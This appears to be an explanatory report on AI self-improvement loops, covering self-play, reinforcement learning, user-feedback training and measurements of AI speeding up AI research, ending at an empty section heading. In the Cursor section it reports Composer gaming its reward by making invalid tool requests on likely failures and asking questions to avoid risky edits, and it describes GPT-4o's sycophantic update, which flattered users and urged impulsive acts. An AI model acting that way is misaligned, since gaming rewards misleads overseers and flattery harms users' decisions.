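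Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and cites a proof that stability requires a sufficiently high share of real data. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses an earlier count of eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone is collapse, while another requires a rapid and critical loss of performance. The face models, with their slowly rising error and missing glasses, collapsed only under the first of these two definitions.

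Some researchers also try to treat the problem during training. *ForTIFAI* (2025) modifies the usual error formula and reports less collapse in Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 3, two families of open-weight models. This could make synthetic data safer to use, but it adds no new information to the loop.

### Answers that pass a check

Checking a model's output can add information that the raw output lacks. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in one attempt out of ten. A program can compare each final answer with the correct one and pick out the successful attempts. Training the model on those makes it more likely to succeed next time.

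The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, including its reasoning.
3. The checker gives each attempt a 1 if the final result is right and a 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
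4. The software compares each mark with the group's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
5. The software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then moves on to new problems.

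If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 81 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2 percent. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the first open account of training a leading reasoning model this way, for its R1 model. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the "zero" version of the recipe, which starts with a model that has only had pre-training, shows it no worked solutions from people or other models, and rewards it for correct results. During training, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. The model found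 its own reasoning steps, but people still had to supply the problems and the answers.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tested this on a model with a trillion parameters, measuring how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct. Both rates rose at first, but then the 1,024-attempt rate levelled off while the single-attempt rate kept rising. The paper's explanation is that training first brings out ways of reasoning that were dormant after pre-training, then makes the model use them more consistently.

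That plateau limits how far the loop can improve a model on a fixed set of problems. First-attempt accuracy can't exceed the share of problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, so if that share stays flat, first-attempt accuracy must eventually stop rising. The limit may still be high, and a model that reliably does what it used to manage once in a thousand attempts is much more useful. Progress beyond the limit requires new problems or a stronger starting model.

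The quality of the answers matters for other kinds of training too. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which software selects model-written questions and a "strong verified labeler" answers them. Each new model trains on all the verified data so far and starts from the same base model, so errors can't build up in its parameters. Much of what the new model learns may come from the labeler, which isn't part of the loop.

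### Self-play

If models could also write their own problems, people would no longer have to supply them. This is self-play, the method that produced AlphaGo Zero.

In Absolute Zero, a single model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the true output. As the solver, the model gets part of this information and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that would produce it. The solver gets a reward for being right. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. A task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight gives the proposer a reward of 0.875.

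Zhao and colleagues report that this training raised the scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Two models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although this training used only programming puzzles. The method's average score was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on problems chosen by people. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

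*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the computer check as well. Its Challenger model writes mathematics questions, and its Solver model answers each one ten times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct, even if it's wrong. Only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree go into the training set, because the rest are probably too easy, too hard or badly posed. The table gives the average scores on mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model.

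| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model gained 6.5 points by its peak, 5.5 of them in that round. Larger models took longer to decline, but all three ended below their best scores.

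One likely reason is that the answers got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark samples of the training data. The majority answer, which the Solver learned from, was right 79 percent of the time in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The researchers treated GPT-4o's own answers as correct, though some will have been wrong.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level, then began to decline in round 9. They also measured how much new material each round contained by training a small language model on the previous round's text and checking how well it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the new text was no harder to predict than the old, so the main model was training on tasks it could already do. They propose giving more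 weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping when this measure stays low. Stopping then avoids the decline, but the loop no longer improves the model.

A proper check prevents the collapse, though not the levelling off. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs it had written. In some runs, a program entered the training data only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With this check, accuracy rose from 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when the model's reward for its predictions depended only on whether they agreed with one another.

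Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward the team tried. When the reward was for agreement, the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. When the reward depended on the true output, the training data filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so the model had no stable answer to learn. Letting in 20 percent of the failed programs did little damage, leaving final accuracy at 65 percent, but letting in 40 percent brought it down to 0.4 percent.

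The runs with a strict gate also stopped improving. The model learned quickly for about 160 training steps, then more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, when it stagnated. By then, fewer than 1 percent of the tasks it proposed were suitable for training. Few of the new tasks were at a useful level of difficulty, so the gate wasn't the main obstacle. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

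The loop seems more fragile for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. *G-Zero* (2026) reports two successful rounds of self-play on such tasks. In an exploratory third round with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate examples because the model's answers had become too short. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats stability as the central finding of self-play research, ahead of the gains.

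The best evidence that self-play can continue for longer comes from formal mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods levelled off because the model wrote needlessly complicated problems that didn't help it learn. They gave the model a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. In fewer than 80 rounds, the new method passed the level at which their strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion solved with four attempts at each problem. The smaller model had an advantage because it made far more attempts, but 200 useful rounds is still far more than R-Zero's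 three or four. The target problems also came from outside the loop, and they helped keep the generated problems useful.

In theory, runs could last even longer. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are connected well enough that each leads to others. Even this would be growth at a steady rate rather than accelerating returns. The number of theorems may also be a poor measure of their value, and Chen and Li propose a way to steer the search away from artificially complex ones.

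### What data from users is worth

Some of the best measurements come from shops and search engines, which were learning from their users long before chatbots. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. The forecast for a product improved as its sales history grew, with diminishing returns, but having more products in the same category made almost no difference. A company can therefore collect much more data as it grows without its predictions getting much better.

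Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied both halves of a feedback loop, in terms of how much user data improves a search engine and how much a better search engine attracts users. To measure the first effect, they spent a year following 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing. As people searched and clicked, Bing reordered its links, and more users clicked on the top one. The economists counted only the part of this increase that came from changes in the top link, because clicks can also change for other reasons, such as a news story getting old.

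Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 helped about as much as going from 10 to 20, but required 100 times as much new data. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click the top link from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and extends results for new search terms to popular ones.

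The second half of the loop was also weak. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, the economists paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of those paid to switch, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. Bing's market share was 3.4 percentage points lower among the people who saw the reversed results, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. When the economists simulated giving Google's data to Bing, Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9 percent.

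For web search, more data improves quality slightly, and better quality brings in few users. Together, these effects are far below the threshold at which a data loop would accelerate. Better quality may do more to attract users to language models, because a developer who compares models before choosing one probably cares more about quality than someone using their browser's default search engine.

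### Training on live users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published results from a much faster loop. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer will do next and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. Under this reward, a suggestion scores better than showing nothing, on average, only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent, so the model learns to withhold suggestions that are less likely to be accepted. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the responses for the next training step.

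The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers saw far fewer bad suggestions, which is an improvement, but the figures don't show that the model had become better at writing code.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and tests the new version, which goes out to users if it passes. In trials on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are useful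 but small for a cycle that can repeat several times a day.

The loop also rewarded some bad habits. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Engineers corrected the reward each time. When Cursor later released Composer 2.5, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. That suggests live user data supplemented other training rather than being the main source of progress.

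OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

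OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

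More users wouldn't have solved this problem, because if people tend to approve of flattery, a million extra ratings would just measure that tendency more precisely. Cursor has a partial safeguard, because users eventually delete code that doesn't work. But someone who gets bad advice about a personal decision may give it a thumbs-up long before finding out it was bad.

### Distillation

Companies can also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation. TinyStories used distillation to train models with fewer than 10 million parameters on stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and these models can write simple but coherent English. Companies do something similar with their own models. OpenAI, for example, describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

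When a rival distills a developer's model, it gets some of the benefit of the feedback loop without paying for the users, chips and failed experiments behind it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. Its developer may have to pay for about a thousand attempts, and for a way to check them, to find one correct solution. A competitor can then buy that solution for the price of one answer from the improved model.

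Releasing a model's weights gives away even more, because other developers can build directly on the parameters without imitating any answers. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. Cursor could therefore use its resources to improve the model for programming instead of repeating Moonshot's pre-training.

Leaks like these can make models obsolete sooner, because rivals need less time and money to catch up. They also make the loop harder to detect, because a company with few users may keep pace with the leaders by learning from their models. Distillation helps the leading company less. Zhao and colleagues point out that it has no stronger model to distil from, so it has to find improvements some other way.

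### From small experiments to frontier models

The model in Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment had 125 million parameters, while Ring-Zero's had a trillion. Size affected the results in these studies. R-Zero's larger models kept improving for more rounds, and Absolute Zero's larger models gained more. Frontier models might therefore improve much more through self-play before levelling off. But both trends rest on three model sizes, none above 14 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to predict what happens at a trillion.

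Small experiments can also be noisy. The training runs reported in G-Zero cost about $2,000 in total, and each result comes from a single run. Two of its tests have only 30 problems each, so a model that solves 30 percent of them could easily score 8 points higher or lower by chance. A difference of a few points between two methods on such a test is weak evidence that one is better. The rise and fall in R-Zero's performance is more convincing, because it appeared in three model sizes and again when Wang and colleagues ran the method for longer.

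Researchers usually keep outside data out of a self-play loop to isolate the loop's effect, but companies have no reason to. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 2.35 points higher after self-play and then training on human-labelled problems than after training on those problems alone. The difference was 3.69 points for a model with 8 billion parameters. A company that keeps buying new problems could go on improving its models long after a closed loop would have stopped, but some of that progress would come from the people who wrote the problems.

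Trials on a live product have a different weakness. Cursor can show that users prefer an updated model to the previous one, but not how good the model would have become if Cursor had spent the same effort on simulated tasks. To measure what user data contributes at the frontier, a company would have to train two models with the same compute, one with data from the previous model's users and one without. That would roughly double the cost of the training run, and the company would have little reason to tell its competitors the result.

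## Studies of AI at work on AI research

A model can also help develop its successor by doing some of the research. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up the research, because AI companies have been adding chips and staff at the same time as AI tools, and because people are poor judges of how much time the tools save them. The best evidence comes from comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it.

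### Randomised trials

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, ran the best-known comparison of work with and without AI between February and June 2025. Experienced developers of open-source software listed tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, so that they could not save it for the tasks that suit it. METR reported that summer that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed that AI was making them faster.

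That trial is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, while the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of them admitted to withholding some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case they were assigned to be done without AI.

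Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of about half. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent.

Some developers also refused to take part, probably partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Task times were hard to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. As the tools improve, the results of this kind of trial become more interesting, but the trial gets harder to run because fewer people will work without the tools.

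METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem. Everyone did the same task with AI, and only the model was randomly assigned. The task was to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Participants had eight hours of active working time. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

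Faster training code helps build the next model, so this trial comes closer to the feedback loop than the earlier ones. It's also striking because Opus 4.6 only came out in February 2026. But one task in a pilot is weak evidence, and running time is an unusually easy goal to work toward because an agent can measure it after every change. An agent choosing which research idea deserves a month of work gets no such quick feedback. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

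### Programmers outside the AI companies

Observational studies have much more data but less control over it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have gone into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month, output per developer had nearly doubled.

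Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't isolate AI's effect, because early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before adopting it. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with the same person's earlier months, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same, to remove company-wide effects. By this method, developers' pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level as their use accumulated. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

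Developers still chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the 1.5 figure is uncertain. It may also be higher than most companies could expect, because this company put no limit on AI spending.

The company adopted stronger models during the study, so the study partly tests whether better models speed people up more. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major releases. The logs don't record which model anyone was using, so they could easily have missed a delayed effect. But the benefit grew steadily with accumulated use, which suggests that part of it comes from people learning to work with AI, and that takes time however quickly the models improve.

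The extra code also had to be reviewed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than humans did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but design problems can take longer to surface than ordinary bugs.

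MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent but produced only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. If coding rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the new releases. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do after the code is written.

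Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 companies that code reviews took longer and drew more comments after companies adopted AI agents, and that reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, people increasingly approved changes without close review. Companies seem to have a choice between slowing down at review and trusting the code more, and only the second keeps most of the speed gained from AI agents.

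These studies of programmers don't cover AI research itself. A researcher at an AI company writes code, but also decides what to try and waits for experiments to run, and the product is a better model rather than a release in an app store. The studies still show how a large gain at one step can become a small gain at the end. Outsiders mostly depend on figures that the companies choose to publish to see what happens in AI research.

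### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher. Until agents can do that job, the time they save depends heavily on how often they finish a task without help.

Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the task by hand. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, the average task takes 2.75 hours, which saves 15 minutes. If it succeeds half the time, the average task takes 2 hours, which saves an hour and makes the work 1.5 times as fast. If explaining and checking took 45 minutes instead, the agent would save nothing at the lower success rate and 45 minutes per task at the higher one.

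These numbers are invented, and real success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If researchers learn to give agents only suitable tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. If they move on to harder tasks, the success rate will understate any improvement in the agents.

Some published figures measure effort more than results. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as its human researchers. That total includes any days the agents spent on dead ends.

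*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no model can yet design its own successor. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into production. The Decoder, which reported these figures, judged the real productivity gain unclear.

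Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, the eightfold figure implies, under standard economic models, that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. As a simplified example, suppose output is code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the importance of code. If s is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

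Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is easy to question. An agent can write three hundred lines where a person would have written fifty. The easiest code to produce may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before, such as a script to chart an experiment of little interest.

Staff surveys are weaker still. Anthropic's engineers have described themselves as four times as productive with AI, but METR's (2026) review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that the survey in the report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. For example, developers in its 2025 trial mistakenly thought AI was making them faster.

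### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The August figure comes from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, in Engadget, and the February figure comes from 新智元.

If 26 percent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74. Research would go 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. Under Amdahl's law in computer science, however fast one part of a job becomes, the rest of the job limits the total speed-up. The table applies the same calculation to each month for which 新智元 gives a figure.

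| 2026 | Share of work led by Claude | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| February | under 1% | 1.01 times |
| May | 12% | 1.14 times |
| July | 22% | 1.28 times |
| August | 26% | 1.35 times |

Real speed-ups can fall below this ceiling because work led by Claude still takes time. If setting up and checking that work takes people a quarter of the time they once spent doing it, a 100-day project takes 80.5 days instead of 74, and research goes 1.24 times as fast as before.

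The share may also measure something other than time. If it were a share of tasks, and the tasks Claude led would take a person one hour on average while the others would take four, Claude would be leading 26 percent of the tasks but only 8 percent of the hours. The ceiling would then be 1.09. Claude's share also rises when agents run hundreds of small analyses that nobody would otherwise have done, but this doesn't shorten anyone's original project.

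But the share can also understate the speed-up, because Claude helps with much of the work that people still lead. A project led by an employee would count towards the human share even if agents wrote all the code. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and Claude doubled the speed of the other 74 percent, a 100-day project would take 37 days, and research would go 2.7 times as fast. Some of the small analyses might also matter, for example by showing early that an expensive training run will fail.

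The ceiling of 1.35 applies only if nothing else changes. Measuring the actual speed of research means measuring the progress it produces.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to assess the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff had unusual access to the company and spent more than eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions but only part of its reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

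Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and clear answers, though news reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described it simply as developing AI twice as quickly.

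When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 is a modest increase.

Faster progress alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. At that share, AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast on the higher estimate and 1.3 times as fast on the lower one. This is the most direct evidence so far that the research loop is changing the pace of progress, though readers have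 to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting that threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be the plausible cause.

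Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each supplies half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the kind of formula used above for code, making methods improve three times as fast without extra chips requires nine times as much research labour. Across Cotra's range, the requirement is four to nine times as much.

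Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to keep adding more labour to sustain the faster pace. By this estimate, each researcher does about ten days' work in a day. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the gain at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate, though such reports have misled people before.

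Other sources convert labour gains into overall progress differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour about five times as fast would double overall progress. It was responding to Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would require about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what the company was then seeing. With estimates this far apart, a measured gain in either labour or progress is weak evidence about the other. Much of the difference depends on how far chips for experiments limit research, which nobody has settled.

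### AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.3-Codex

Individual cases show the research loop operating, but they are poor evidence of its total effect because companies publicise their successes. The clearest example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each new version, and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, which made one important operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

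Gemini had thus helped to train Gemini, with a measurable but small saving of 1 percent of training time, which is less than a day on a three-month run. The figures imply that the improved operation took up about a twentieth of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 percent. Large runs are very expensive, so the saving is valuable to Google, but a successor that arrives a day early hardly changes when a model becomes obsolete. For the feedback loop to determine how quickly models become obsolete, a company would need a long series of such gains, or gains in parts of the work that take up more of the time.

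When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it said the team had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. OpenAI had no second project without this help for comparison, so it is unclear how much time the model saved. It might have been weeks or only a few hours.

### Does friction absorb the gains?

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that friction prevents runaway progress. He thinks models do become central to building their successors, but that some of the benefit is lost at each turn of the loop. The studies of programmers fit this view well, since coding increased far more than releases did and work piled up at review. AlphaEvolve fits too, since a 23 percent improvement to one part of training became a 1 percent improvement across the whole training run.

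This friction does not necessarily stop the loop. If AI adds enough, the gains left after friction can still speed up the next round, and acceleration depends on whether those gains grow. Lambert's position is therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast. A company could double its pace once, as AI took over the work it was suited to, and then stay at that speed or slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

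The counterargument is that friction today comes from tasks people still do, and AI is taking those over. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to relieve some bottlenecks as it improves. According to Lorica, METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

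Amdahl's law partly supports this reply. The share of work that Claude leads has risen by about four or five percentage points a month since February, without accelerating. But each equal increase in the share raises the ceiling on the overall speedup by more than the last. The ceiling is 1.33 times at 25 percent, 2 times at 50 percent, 4 times at 75 percent and 10 times at 90 percent. If the trend continued, Claude would lead half of the work in early 2027.

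The trend might not continue, because companies hand over the easiest work first, and the last tenth may consist of the tasks AI does worst, such as judging which direction is worth a year of computing. If AI's share of the work stayed at 75 percent, this part of the speed-up could not exceed fourfold, however good the models became at their share. Chips are a separate limit, since an experiment that occupies a data centre for a month takes a month whether a person or an AI designed it. Cotra, by contrast, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from the same period, a single year of faster progress at one company, reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

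## Capability measurements: is progress accelerating?

Cotra's extrapolation only works if the pace of progress keeps rising. Checking this requires a measure that works over several years, but according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Most claims about acceleration therefore rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon.

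### How Epoch builds its index

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. They use item response theory, which works out from the same set of marks how able each pupil is and how hard each exam was. The ECI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

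Epoch's software finds the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the table of scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. Models can take different sets of tests as long as the sets overlap. When a model takes both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores show how much harder the second is, which helps the software estimate the capability of every other model that took the hard test. Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because very high and very low scores are weak evidence of capability.

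The formula works equally well in any units, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which were released just under 14 months apart. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

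1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark.
2. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
3. The AI model attempts every task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
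5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve also gives the task length for other success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as having a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80 percent chance on tasks of about 70 minutes. On a curve through those two points, its chance of completing a four-hour task is about two in three.

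A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who knew the project might have been much faster, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a day and a half of an employee's work. The tasks also have clear instructions and marking, and METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier.

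### The break in 2024

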